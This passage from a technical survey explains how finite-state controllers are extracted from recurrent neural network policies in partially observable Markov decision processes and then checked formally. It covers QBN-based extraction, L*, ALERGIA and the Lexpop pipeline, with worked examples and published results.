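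QMDP first treats the environment as an ordinary MDP. It computes Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards with full sight of the state. This is feasible for millions of states. It then scores an action under a belief b by averaging over the states the agent might be in:

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, a).

The formula allows for uncertainty about the present state but assumes that all partial observability disappears after a single step (*Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, 2014). The resulting values are therefore upper bounds on what an agent can achieve.

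To generate the data, Carr and colleagues use the model checker Storm to compute an optimal policy for the MDP. They pick a possible start state, run the policy with full access to the state, and then delete the states from the record, keeping only the sequence of observations and actions. In the corridor example, a sequence would contain the sign "left", many identical corridor cells, the junction and a left turn. The policy never used the sign, because the state includes which side it was on. But a network trained on many of these sequences can learn that the sign predicts the turn.

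If nothing in the observations predicts the action, the network learns to choose each action about as often as it appears in the records. In the earlier five-state example, the recorded policy goes up first from two of the three identical-looking start states and down first from the third. A network trained on these records goes up with probability 0.67 and down with probability 0.33.

The network has an input layer, an LSTM layer and a softmax layer that turns the LSTM's output into action probabilities. Carr and colleagues trained it to predict the recorded action, using about 4,500 samples for a 5 × 5 grid and about a million for a 20 × 20 grid. For grids of 20 × 20 and larger, they took the training data from a 10 × 10 grid with the same observations and actions. The network's accuracy was between 84 and 90 per cent across the grid sizes. One would not expect 100 per cent, because the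 recorded actions depend on states hidden from the network.

### Building the controller

Carr and colleagues insert a QBN for the hidden states directly before the softmax layer. Like Koul and colleagues, they then run the modified network and record its transitions in a table. Their table has one row per node and one column for each combination of action and next observation, and each entry gives the next node. Their grid problems have four actions and 256 observations, so the table has 1,024 columns. They get the action rule by querying the softmax layer for each node and observation, so the controller samples its actions from the network's probabilities.

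The same node, action and observation can sometimes lead to different next nodes. This can happen if the LSTM layer continues from the unrounded vector, but not in Koul and colleagues' version, where the code alone determines the next memory. A random memory update could represent such cases, but Carr and colleagues decided that the extra sampling was not worth it because adding memory beyond six to eight nodes brought little improvement.

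Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, later filled the table without simulation. They decoded each node back into a hidden vector, fed in every possible observation and recorded which node resulted. This covers combinations of node and observation that a limited number of simulated runs might miss.

The size of the controller depends on a number called B_h, which the papers use in two senses. In descriptions of the QBN, B_h is the number of neurons in its middle layer, so there are up to 3^B_h memory nodes. In the 2021 paper's description of the loop and its results, B_h is the maximum number of memory nodes. With B_h = 8, the first sense allows 6,561 nodes and the second allows eight. The extracted controllers were small, with between two and 16 nodes in the 2020 paper.

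### Critical pairs

Carr and colleagues used PRISM to check LTL specifications on the induced Markov chain and Storm to compute expected rewards. Both tools solve for every pair of environment state and memory node at once, so the results also give the agent's probability of success from any pair it reaches during a run.

The loop uses these values to find where the agent fails. For specifications that limit the probability of a bad outcome, Carr and colleagues (2019) defined a state as critical if the probability of that outcome from the state exceeds a threshold, which may differ from the one in the specification. A decision is critical if the controller gives positive probability to an action that can lead to a critical state. Because the threshold is adjustable, critical states can exist even when the controller satisfies the specification.

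In the later papers, the critical items are pairs of a state and a memory node, because the same state can be safe with one node and hopeless with another, as corridor-R is with r and ℓ respectively. In the five-state example, a one-node controller that always goes up reaches the target from only one of the three start states. Its critical pairs are the other two start states, each paired with the single node.

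### More memory or more data?

A controller can fail because it has too few nodes to represent what the network learned, or because the network itself did not learn enough. Carr and colleagues use the randomness of the controller's choices at the critical pairs to decide between the two. For a distribution μ over the actions, they compute the entropy

H(μ) = −Σₐ μ(a) · log μ(a),

taking the logarithm to the base |A|, the number of actions. The result is 0 if the controller always chooses the same action and 1 if it gives all actions the same probability. With four actions, an even split between two of them gives 0.5.

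The method averages the entropy over all critical pairs and compares the result with a fixed threshold, 0.5 in the examples. If the average is above the threshold, the network gets more training data, because a nearly even spread at an important decision suggests a situation that the training data did not cover. If the average is at or below the threshold, the controller gets more memory, up to a set maximum, because the network seems to have a clear preference and a finer division of its hidden states may reproduce it better. The always-up controller has entropy 0 at both of its critical pairs, so the loop adds a node, which makes the successful two-node controller possible.

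The outline of the 2020 paper reverses this rule in both the preprint and the published version, stating that more memory is needed when entropy is high. This appears to be a mistake, because in the paper's detailed section high entropy requires more data, and its worked example adds memory when entropy is 0. The 2021 paper also follows this approach throughout.

Experiments give the rule some support. On a 5 × 5 grid, Carr and colleagues extracted controllers of three sizes from networks trained on between about 1,000 and 100,000 samples. Entropy fell as the training data grew. Controllers with more memory chose less arbitrarily than smaller ones when the network had been trained on a lot of data, but more arbitrarily when it had been trained on little, so adding nodes at that stage would have been counterproductive.

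However, entropy measures how undecided the network is, so it doesn't detect confident mistakes. Suppose a badly trained network stores the wrong side when it reads the sign in the corridor, then confidently turns the wrong way at the junction. The entropy there is 0, so the loop adds memory nodes even though the network needs better data. The rule also leaves out the memory update, which is where this mistake happens.

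### Changing the policy that produces the data

More data from the same policy would not always help. In the five-state example, the network's split of 0.67 to 0.33 has an entropy of 0.92, well above the threshold. But the split correctly reflects the recorded policy, which goes up from two of the three start states. More records from that policy would contain the same proportions, so the loop changes the policy that generates the data.

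It does so with a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear. For an observation z that occurs in critical situations, the program looks for action probabilities π(a | z) that make the worst case as good as possible:

maximize the smallest pₛ among all states s with O(s) = z, where pₛ = Σₐ π(a | z) · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · p\*(s′).

Here p\*(s′) is the probability of success from the next state, which the model checker has already computed. All states with the same observation must share the same action probabilities.

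Suppose two states X and Y look alike. Action a always succeeds in X and always fails in Y, and action b succeeds with probability 0.8 in both. A policy that sees the state takes a in X and b in Y, so its records require the network to choose differently in two states it may be unable to tell apart. If the agent takes a with probability q in both, its chance of success is 0.8 + 0.2q in X and 0.8 − 0.8q in Y. The lower of these two chances is highest at q = 0, so the program chooses b in both states, and the new records no longer contradict each other.

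This adjustment is local, and Carr and colleagues do not claim that it solves the whole problem. At the junction in the corridor, one side requires a left turn and the other a right turn. The program recommends turning at random, which gives the best worst-case probability of a correct turn, 1/2. Memory could distinguish the two cases, but the program uses only the current observation. If the sampling policy followed the program's recommendation there, half of the recorded turns would be wrong.

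New runs then start from the critical pairs instead of the usual start states, so the network trains on many more of the situations in which it failed. After retraining, the loop extracts and checks a new controller. In three test problems, the number of critical states fell and the controllers performed better over ten rounds, with little change after the eighth. Carr and colleagues did not train a comparison network on the same amount of ordinary data, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from choosing the critical situations rather than from longer training.

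The loop is sound but not complete. If the model checker verifies that an extracted controller satisfies the specification on the POMDP, that result holds however poor the training data were. If the loop stops after ten rounds without finding such a controller, the specification may still be possible to meet.

### Tasks that never end

Some requirements concern the whole of an infinite run. One of the test problems asks the agent to visit two places, G1 and G2, again and again for ever, and never to hit an obstacle X:

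□◇G1 ∧ □◇G2 ∧ ¬◇X.

The current position does not show how the agent is doing on this task, because in the same cell it may be on its way to G1 or to G2. A deterministic Rabin automaton can keep track of this. It is a finite machine that reads the labels of the states the agent passes through. It comes with one or more pairs of sets, a "good" set and a "bad" set, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. For this formula, four states are enough:

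| Automaton state | At G1 | At G2 | Elsewhere | At an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting for G1 | waiting for G2 | unchanged | unchanged | failed |
| waiting for G2 | unchanged | round complete | unchanged | failed |
| round complete | waiting for G2 | waiting for G1 | waiting for G1 | failed |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

The good set contains only "round complete" and the bad set only "failed". An agent completes infinitely many rounds if it alternates between the two places forever, but only finitely many if it stops at G1. Every LTL formula has such an automaton. Its size is doubly exponential in the number of labels in the worst case, but heuristics usually keep it manageable.

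Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe how to combine the automaton with a POMDP. The states of the product are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state, and the transition probabilities are

T′((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = T(s′ | s, a) if q′ is the automaton's next state after q and the labels of s, and 0 otherwise.

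The observations stay the same, so the agent does not automatically see q. If its sensors do not show that it has reached G1, it has to infer its progress as well as its position.

The product turns a question about infinite runs into one about reaching certain states. Bouton and colleagues look for end components, which are sets of product states where a suitable policy can keep the run forever and can still get from any state to any other. If an end component contains "round complete" and not "failed", they treat its states as success states, and the task is then to reach one of them.

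The check is simpler when a controller has already fixed all the choices. Every run of a finite Markov chain eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and in which it visits each state infinitely often. The controller succeeds from such a set with probability 1 if the set contains "round complete" and not "failed", and with probability 0 otherwise. The model checker has to find these sets in the chain after fixing the controller, because an end component in the product with its choices still open shows only that some policy could keep completing rounds. A particular controller might enter that component and then stay at G1.

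The task-aware version of the loop uses the product twice. First, the policy that generates the training data takes into account which place comes next. Second, critical situations become triples of node, environment state and automaton state, so they can show, for example, that a cell is dangerous only on the way to G2. Bouton and colleagues note that no product is necessary for a requirement with a single "until" or "eventually", such as avoiding obstacles until the agent reaches G1, because checking it is already a matter of reaching certain states.

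### How well the loop worked

The main test problems use square grids, and the number after each name is the side length. In Navigation, the agent has to reach G1 while avoiding several fixed obstacles and one that moves at random. It detects obstacles only within a small area around itself. In Slippery, it has to keep visiting both G1 and G2 forever, and each move has a 0.1 probability of slipping to the left and the same probability of slipping to the right. Carr and colleagues ran ten rounds of retraining in every case, even if a controller was already good enough, and reported the probability of success. They compared their results with those of PRISM-POMDP, which approximates the belief space with a fully observable model. Each run was limited to 12 gigabytes of memory and about 28 hours.

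| Problem | PRISM-POMDP | Hand-designed memory | Extracted | Extracted, with automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation(4) | 0.93 (1,035 s) | 0.92 (85 s) | 0.92 (160 s) | 0.91 (178 s) |
| Navigation(5) | out of memory | 0.92 (253 s) | 0.95 (312 s) | 0.95 (451 s) |
| Navigation(10) | out of memory | 0.83 (1,489 s) | 0.85 (2,561 s) | 0.85 (3,210 s) |
| Navigation(30) | out of memory | 0.95 (25,191 s) | 0.97 (61,350 s) | out of time |
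| Slippery(4) | 0.90 (5 s) | 0.78 (68 s) | 0.80 (180 s) | 0.85 (201 s) |
| Slippery(5) | 0.93 (83 s) | 0.89 (84 s) | 0.89 (213 s) | 0.91 (355 s) |
| Slippery(20) | out of memory | 0.99 (1,580 s) | 0.99 (2,385 s) | 0.99 (3,312 s) |

Model checking took little time on small grids. Navigation(5) took 312 seconds, of which training took 206, extracting the controller and applying it to the model took 80, and model checking took just over two. These proportions changed as the grids grew, and Navigation(40) ran out of time mainly because building and checking the Markov chain took too long.

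Navigation(30) took about 17 hours. The results table gives its size as 4,045,840 states, but the formula in the table of problem sizes, the side length to the fourth power, gives 810,000. By either count, it is more than three thousand times as large as Navigation(4), the largest Navigation problem that PRISM-POMDP solved, so the paper's claim of an improvement by three orders of magnitude holds.

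The automaton made no real difference in Navigation, as expected for an "until" requirement. In Slippery(4), it raised the probability from 0.80 to 0.85, halfway to PRISM-POMDP's 0.90. On the larger Slippery grids, there was little room for improvement. Carr and colleagues put the extra computing time at about 150 per cent, but the increases in their results are smaller, from 11 per cent in Slippery(4) to 132 per cent in Slippery(10).

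The extracted policies are within 2 per cent of the optimum on some small problems. Both the 2020 and the 2021 paper describe the policies this way, but it isn't true in general. The table below compares the extracted controllers with the best result from PRISM-POMDP or from SolvePOMDP, a planning tool for expected rewards. In Maze and Grid, the agent must find a goal in as few steps as possible. In RockSample, a rover earns rewards for drilling good rocks.

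| Problem | Measure | Best solver | Extracted controller | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(1) | expected steps | 4.30 | 4.33 | 0.7% |
| Maze(5) | expected steps | 12.04 | 13.29 | 10% |
| Grid(4) | expected steps | 4.13 | 4.20 | 1.7% |
| Grid(5) | expected steps | 5.42 | 5.91 | 9% |
| Navigation(4) | probability | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1% |
| Slippery(4) | probability | 0.90 | 0.80 | 11% |
| RockSample[5,5] | expected reward | 19.23 | 15.00 | 22% |

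The optimum is unknown for the grids where the other tools ran out of memory. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the 0.97 for Navigation(30) is at most 0.03 too low, but the 0.85 for Navigation(10) could be as much as 0.15 too low. Results can also vary for the same problem. The 2020 paper gives 0.90 for Navigation(10), with exactly the same running time. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that extraction involves chance and that they always reported the first controller they obtained.

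### When the agent has to look for information

RockSample is the clearest failure, and it stems from the training data. The rover is told where the rocks are but not which ones are good. It can check a rock with a sensor, which becomes less reliable with distance. The training data comes from a policy that sees the state, including which rocks are good, so that policy has no reason to use the sensor. Carr and colleagues report that the sensor action never appears in the data.

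Averaging over beliefs would not solve this, as a small example shows. Suppose the rover stands on a rock that is good or bad with equal probability. Drilling a good rock earns 10 points, drilling a bad one loses 10, and a sensor check always shows which it is, with no penalty. The best plan is to check first and drill only if the rock is good, which earns 5 points on average. QMDP also values the check at 5, but it gives waiting for one step the same value because it assumes that the agent will see the state afterwards. A rover that waits actually learns nothing and can expect 0 points. More generally, *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) notes that solvers of this kind do not take actions outside the optimal MDP policy, and many ways of gathering information are outside it. According to *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025), any reduction in uncertainty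 under QMDP is incidental.

The problem does not arise in the corridor, because the agent has to pass the sign. If the sign were in a side room, the recorded policy would never go there, so the network would have no examples showing that the detour is useful. More memory or a better QBN could not make up for the missing examples.

Carr and colleagues worked around the problem by making the agent check the nearest rock occasionally, a method they call far from optimal. The extracted controllers earned 16.11, 15.00 and 19.53 points on three sizes of RockSample, against 18.04, 19.23 and 21.46 for SolvePOMDP. Controllers with hand-designed memory also did better, earning 17.71, 18.40 and 20.32. The model checker's figures for the extracted controllers are still correct. Verification can show that a controller is poor, but the loop can improve it only if the new training data contain better behaviour.

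### When the probabilities are uncertain

The loop also assumes that the POMDP's probabilities are exactly right. Galesloot and colleagues relaxed this assumption by replacing single probabilities with intervals. In one of their problems, an aircraft must avoid another whose pilot responds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. They evaluate each extracted controller against the least favourable probabilities in these intervals, which gives a bound that holds for every model in the range.

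A linear program then searches for a POMDP within the intervals that is especially bad for the current controller, and the network's next round of training data comes from this model. In the aircraft problem, the median worst-case cost over 20 runs was 103.3, compared with 116.0 for an earlier method that optimizes a controller of fixed size. No policy could achieve a cost below 94.2, even if it observed the full state.

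The training policies again came from QMDP or a slightly better approximation, and the method did worst on a problem that requires the agent to gather information. Extraction was another weak point, because if the controller represents the network badly, the program finds a model on which the controller does badly but which is little help in finding the network's own weaknesses. Galesloot and colleagues compared QBNs trained after the network or together with it, and k-means clustering of the hidden states. Clustering gave the best results overall, and they describe how best to extract a finite-state representation as an open problem.

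## Can a controller be learned from the network's behaviour alone?

QBNs and clustering both work on the network's hidden states. Other methods rely mainly or entirely on the network's behaviour. They record its outputs on sequences of inputs and build a finite machine that reproduces them. Some choose the input sequences themselves, while others use recordings of the network acting in its environment. If the network behaves like a small finite machine, these methods can recover that machine, but no finite number of tests can confirm that the network behaves this way.

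### Learning by queries

Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm, published in 1987, learns a deterministic finite automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the target accepts a given string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

L\* keeps a table with strings as rows and endings as columns. Each entry records whether the target accepts the row's string followed by the column's ending. Two strings with different rows must lead to different states, while L\* treats strings with identical rows as leading to the same state until a counterexample shows otherwise.

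*On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) illustrates this with a language that contains the empty string, ab, abab and so on. At first the only column is the empty ending. The target accepts the empty string but rejects a and b, so L\* needs a second state for rejected strings and uses a to represent it. L\* then tests aa, which the target rejects, and ab, which the target accepts. It can now propose an automaton with two states. Both letters lead from the accepting state to the rejecting state, where a changes nothing and b leads back to the accepting state.

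This automaton wrongly accepts bb, and the equivalence query returns that string. L\* had treated a and b as equivalent, but adding another b to each gives ab, which the target accepts, and bb, which it rejects. L\* therefore adds the ending b as a column, and a third state appears:

| String | With nothing added | With b added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accepted | rejected | 1 |
| a | rejected | accepted | 2 |
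| b | rejected | rejected | 3 |
| ab | accepted | rejected | 1 |
| aa, ba, bb | rejected | rejected | 3 |

The new automaton is correct, so the next equivalence query succeeds. Angluin proved that L\* finds the smallest correct automaton if the target has finitely many states and every query gets a correct answer. The number of steps is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

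For a policy, the table would contain actions instead of "accepted" and "rejected". In the corridor example, the single column "junction" would separate the histories after which the network turns left from those after which it turns right.

A membership query is easy to answer by running the trained network on the string. An equivalence query would have to compare the network with the automaton on infinitely many strings, which is undecidable in general. Each of the following methods replaces the equivalence query with a weaker check.

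### Checking one approximation against another

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, make some use of the hidden states. They divide the hidden-state space into regions and treat each region as a state of a second automaton, much as Omlin and Giles did with their grid. They then explore this automaton and the one from L\* side by side. If the two disagree, at least one does not match the network, and running the network shows which.

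Suppose L\* has found the two corridor nodes ℓ and r, but the partition still has only one region. The exploration reaches this region after a left sign, with L\*'s machine in ℓ, and again after a right sign, with the machine in r. The method finds an ending that separates ℓ from r, here "junction", and runs the network on both histories with this ending added. If the network turns left in one case and right in the other, L\*'s machine is correct and the region is too coarse. A classifier then splits the region in two by drawing a curved boundary between the two hidden states. If L\*'s machine predicts either turn wrongly, the method instead returns that history to L\* as a counterexample.

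Weiss and colleagues start with one region for the whole space. To keep the method from accepting a tiny automaton too early, they make the first split much finer than later ones, cutting along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting hidden states differ most. Each later split adds one region.

Because L\* adds a state only when the network's outputs require it, a bad partition cannot make the extracted automaton more complicated than the network's behaviour. A bad partition can do this with a QBN, as it did in one of Koul and colleagues' Tracker tests.

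The method recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds each, from networks with two layers of 100 hidden units. In a further 54 experiments on random languages, it found the exact automaton behind the training data in 36. Omlin and Giles's grid method did not finish within 1,000 seconds on networks of this kind. Even with two intervals per hidden unit, the grid for the smallest of these networks had 2⁵⁰ boxes.

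Weiss and colleagues also compared their equivalence check with random testing. They trained a network on strings of letters and parentheses in which every opening parenthesis needs a matching closing one. No finite automaton can check this for unlimited nesting. Within 400 seconds, their method produced an automaton that handled parentheses nested eight deep and agreed with the network on 99.98 per cent of the training strings. With random testing, L\* produced an automaton that handled only two levels of nesting and agreed on 87.12 per cent, because random strings rarely contain deeply nested parentheses.

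The method is also good at finding a network's mistakes. One network had correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings as valid or invalid email addresses, but the search soon found that it wrongly accepted "25.net". Before running out of time, L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. In the journal version, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2024) attribute such large automata for simple languages to the network's failure to learn the intended rule.

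The search stops when the two automata agree, but both can differ from the network in the same way. In one experiment, the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

### Random tests with a bound

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, treat the network entirely as a black box. They replace the equivalence query with a random test, which the automaton passes if it agrees with the network on every string in the sample. The result is "probably approximately correct". With confidence at least 1 − δ, the automaton and the network disagree on a random string with probability at most ε. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the number of strings needed for the i-th test:

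m = (1/ε) · (i · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)), rounded up.

Suppose the true probability of disagreement is greater than ε. Then the probability that m independent strings all miss the disagreement is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The formula makes this last bound equal to δ/2^i. L\* may need many tests, and each one gives a bad automaton another chance to pass, but the probability that one ever passes is at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which never exceeds δ.

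With ε = δ = 0.001, the second test needs 8,295 strings. Making ε ten times smaller requires about ten times as many strings, but making δ ten times smaller adds only about 2,300.

The bound applies only to strings drawn from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose there are five possible observations, all equally likely at each step, and the network fails only on sequences that begin with one particular series of ten observations. Fewer than one random sequence in nine million begins that way, so a sample of 8,295 would almost certainly miss the failure. The statement that the error is below 0.001 would still be true, but the network would fail every day if the environment produced that series daily.

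L\* may also never finish, because a recurrent network can recognise languages that no finite automaton can. Mayr and Yovine therefore limit the number of states and the length of the query strings. If the algorithm reaches a limit before an automaton passes the test, the disagreements in the last sample give a weaker bound on the error.

### Replaying a violation on the network

An approximate automaton can violate a requirement that the network satisfies. Mayr and colleagues trained a network on event sequences from a car's cruise controller. The requirement was that no braking event occur before the driver had accelerated or switched on the cruise control. Of the seven automata they managed to extract, five violated it. For one of these five, they generated two million sequences and found no violating sequence that both the automaton and the network accepted, so as far as they could tell,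 the violations existed only in the automata.

They avoid this problem by applying L\* directly to the set of violations, which are the strings that the network accepts but the requirement forbids. If the learned automaton accepts any string, the network definitely violates the requirement, because L\* creates an accepting state only after the network has accepted a forbidden string. If the automaton is empty and passes the random test, the probability of a violation is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. For the cruise controller, every run produced an empty automaton in less than a second.

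In another case, the network had to separate normal from abnormal computer logs. It let no abnormal log through in a balanced test set of 33,600, but L\* still found violations in every run. The network accepted logs containing symbols that had occurred only in abnormal logs.

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use a model checker while L\* is still learning:

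1. L\* proposes an automaton, and the model checker looks for a forbidden string that it accepts.
2. If there is one, they run the network on that string. If the network accepts it too, the violation is real and the search ends. Otherwise the string is a counterexample to the automaton, and L\* continues.
3. If the automaton satisfies the requirement, they test at random whether the network accepts any string that the automaton rejects. Such a string also goes back to L\*. If the sample contains none, the method reports that the requirement holds, up to the statistical error.

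They compared this with two simpler methods on 30 networks and 138 requirements, with a limit of ten minutes per case.

| Method | Violations found | Average time | Average length of counterexample | Average number of queries to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing alone | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Check during learning | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

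The property-directed method, which checks during learning, was the fastest but found fewer violations than random testing, so it missed a real violation in at least 13 cases. This is consistent with its guarantee, which only limits how probable violations are.

The automaton also helps explain failures. One counterexample was the string abcee, whose first part, abce, formed a loop in the automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated this part up to 100 times before the final e, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting string. They found loops of this kind for 81 of the 109 counterexamples.

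A very crude automaton can be enough to find a real violation. In another test, seven networks had to recognise possible chains of contact between people, as in tracing an infection. For each network, a two-state automaton led to a forbidden chain that the network accepted. Showing that a requirement holds takes much more work. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) uses a random test of log(2/γ)/(2ε²) strings, where 1 − γ is the confidence. The 2020 paper mistakenly swaps ε and γ. With both at 0.001, the test needs about 3.8 million strings. The number is this large because the inequality behind the formula covers samples with any number of disagreements. Mayr and colleagues' formula, which Khmelnitsky and colleagues adopted for the two methods that learn an automaton, covers only samples with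 no disagreements.

These experiments concern networks that accept or reject strings. Khmelnitsky and colleagues left the study of agents that act in an environment to future work. In a POMDP, a single bad run is usually not enough to violate a specification, because the specification limits the probability of bad runs. To show a violation, one would have to replay enough bad runs for their combined probability to exceed that limit.

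Suppose an extracted corridor controller always turns the wrong way after a right sign. A run with a right sign and exactly one corridor cell has probability 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.025. If the network also fails on this run, it violates P≥0.99 (◇ goal). To refute P≥0.9 (◇ goal), the network must fail on all five runs with one to five cells, which together have probability 0.113. For a network that chooses its actions at random, one would multiply each run's probability by the network's probabilities for the actions in it.

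### Learning from recorded runs

ALERGIA, which Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994, learns a probabilistic machine from recorded sequences, without queries. Hudák and colleagues apply a later version to the observations and actions of a trained policy.

ALERGIA first arranges the recordings in a prefix tree. Runs that begin the same way share a path from the root until they first differ, so each node stands for one history. The algorithm then merges nodes whose recorded futures are statistically indistinguishable. To test two nodes, it compares how often the policy chose each action after each possible next observation, and it repeats the comparison further down their branches. After the last merge, it estimates the controller's probabilities from the combined counts.

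As an example, take 4,000 runs of a slightly random policy in the corridor. About 2,000 runs have a left sign. Of these, about 100 reach the junction after one corridor cell and 95 after two. Suppose that the policy made the following turns:

| History before the junction | Left turns | Right turns |
|---|---|---|
| left sign, one cell | 90 | 10 |
| left sign, two cells | 84 | 11 |
| right sign, one cell | 12 | 88 |

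Hudák and colleagues use a χ² test, which measures how far such counts are from what one would expect if both rows had the same underlying probabilities. For two rows and two actions, with counts a and b in one row and c and d in the other, the statistic is

χ² = n(ad − bc)² / ((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)),

where n is the sum of all four counts. For the two left-sign histories this gives 0.13. The usual cutoff at the 5 per cent level is 3.84, so the difference could easily be chance. If the rest of their futures also match, ALERGIA merges the two nodes and estimates the probability of a left turn as 174/195, or 0.89. For the histories with one cell but different signs, the statistic is 122, so ALERGIA keeps them apart.

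In the tree, the two-cell history comes directly after the one-cell history. Merging them creates a loop, so another corridor cell leads back to the same node. Such loops turn a tree that grows with run length into a finite controller.

The test can merge two histories that are not equivalent if it has too little data to tell them apart. In this example, only about five runs with a left sign reach the junction after exactly 60 cells. If the policy had begun to forget the sign by then and turned left only 80 per cent of the time, the most likely record would be four left turns and one right turn. Comparing this record with the one-cell history gives a statistic of 0.5, so the two histories would be merged and the forgetting would be missed.

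More data reduces this problem. As the data grows without limit, ALERGIA converges to a controller with the same structure as the one underlying the network, if such a finite controller exists. A recurrent network may not have one. For example, if the probability of a left turn fell slightly with every corridor cell, no two histories of different length would be exactly equivalent. With more data, the test would separate more of them and the controller would keep growing. The convergence theorem also gives no error bound for any particular number of runs.

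### Randomness, observations and size

L\* assumes that the same query always gets the same answer, which is not true of a policy that chooses its actions at random. Recording only the most likely action would discard the randomness. Recording the exact probabilities would give almost every history its own state, because a network rarely produces exactly the same numbers after two different histories. ALERGIA avoids both problems by comparing frequencies and allowing for chance variation.

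Large observation sets are hard for both algorithms. L\* has to test every observation from every state. One of Hudák and colleagues' problems has about 158,000 observations, so three states would require 474,000 rows. Many of the histories would also be impossible in the environment, such as a left sign followed by a right sign in the corridor, and the network's behaviour on them may be erratic because they never occurred in training. ALERGIA uses only histories that occurred, but when there are many observations, each history occurs only a few times, which weakens its tests. If an observation never occurred at some node, the data also don't determine what the controller should do there.

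Neither algorithm lets the user choose the number of nodes. *DeepDFA* (2024) notes that merging states step by step is greedy and may miss the best automaton, while exact methods find the smallest automaton that fits the data but scale poorly. Aichernig and colleagues (2024) point out that deciding whether some machine with at most k states fits a given set of recordings is NP-complete. They approach this problem by training a recurrent network whose structure corresponds to such a machine.

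Hudák and colleagues do something similar for random policies with what they call a self-interpretable network. They train a second network to predict the original policy's recorded actions, and its only memory is a choice among a fixed number of nodes. Unlike with a QBN, the user sets this number directly. To choose the next node, the network computes a score pᵢ for each node, adds random noise gᵢ and applies

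softmax((p + g)/τ).

Because the noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, each node has the highest total with the correct probability. The temperature τ controls how close the result is to choosing a single node. If the totals for two nodes are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at τ = 0.1. Training starts with a high τ, where the function is smooth enough to learn from, and gradually lowers τ. This avoids the biased straight-through gradient of a QBN.

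Hudák and colleagues then extracted the controller as Galesloot and colleagues did, by running the network for every combination of node and observation. The network can only extrapolate for combinations that never occurred in the recordings.

On their seven single-POMDP problems, Hudák and colleagues limited the self-interpretable network's controllers to three nodes, while ALERGIA produced controllers averaging between four and 20 nodes. In the worst case, verification took six times as long with ALERGIA's larger controller. The self-interpretable network has no convergence guarantee, but they found that it often worked better in practice.

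Both of Hudák and colleagues' methods use only recorded observations and actions, so they do not depend on the policy's architecture. In principle, they would also work for a transformer, which uses earlier inputs directly instead of updating a hidden state, but the experiments used only LSTM policies.

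## How well does extraction work on policies trained by deep reinforcement learning?

Extraction works well on most single POMDPs, where small controllers perform almost as well as the networks they imitate. The best evidence comes from Lexpop, which Hudák and colleagues presented in 2026. Lexpop trains a recurrent network by deep reinforcement learning, extracts a finite-state controller from recordings of the network's behaviour, and uses Storm to compute the controller's exact value. On five of seven test problems, the extracted controllers beat those that a leading planning tool built directly from the POMDP. Extraction loses more performance when a single controller has to work in many different environments.

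Carr and colleagues trained their networks to imitate a policy that sees the state, so the training data contained no actions taken only to gather information. A Lexpop network learns from the rewards it earns in its own runs, so it can discover by trial and error when gathering information leads to higher rewards later.

### Training on a fast simulator

Lexpop uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO repeatedly runs the current policy, then updates it to make actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. It limits how much each update can change the policy.

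PPO constantly needs new runs, so training speed depends heavily on the simulator. Storm is mainly a verification tool, and it simulated POMDPs too slowly for this purpose. Hudák and colleagues wrote a simulator that reads the model with Storm, stores the transition probabilities in arrays, and advances 256 copies of the environment at once. With it, 4,000 rounds of training took about 23 minutes per problem. The networks were small, with an LSTM layer of 32 units.

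PPO's training objective only approximates the specification. When the task was to reach a target, the network earned an artificial reward of 40 for getting there. Training also discounted rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, which the specifications do not. Reaching the target after 100 steps was therefore worth 61 per cent as much as reaching it immediately, and after 600 steps only 5 per cent. A factor of 0.99 changed the best policy significantly, while training became unstable at 0.999. Storm evaluates the extracted controller on the original specification, so these choices can make the controller worse without making its computed value wrong.

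Many of these models allow only some of the actions in each state. When Hudák and colleagues removed the unavailable actions from the network's choices, training sometimes broke down, because PPO assumes that the actions in its data come from the network's own probabilities. They therefore let the network choose any action during training, and the simulator replaced an unavailable action with a random available one. They did remove unavailable actions when recording the data for extraction, so the controller imitates a slightly modified version of the trained policy. They report that removing these actions had a small effect on performance and made extraction more stable.

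### A network with a chosen number of memory nodes

The recordings cover 4,001 steps in each of 256 parallel environments, about a million steps in total. Hudák and colleagues gave the same recordings to ALERGIA, which merges histories with similar futures, and to their own self-interpretable network. They designed this network to fix three problems with the QBN: the number of possible codes grows exponentially, the memory update cannot be random, and the straight-through gradient is biased.

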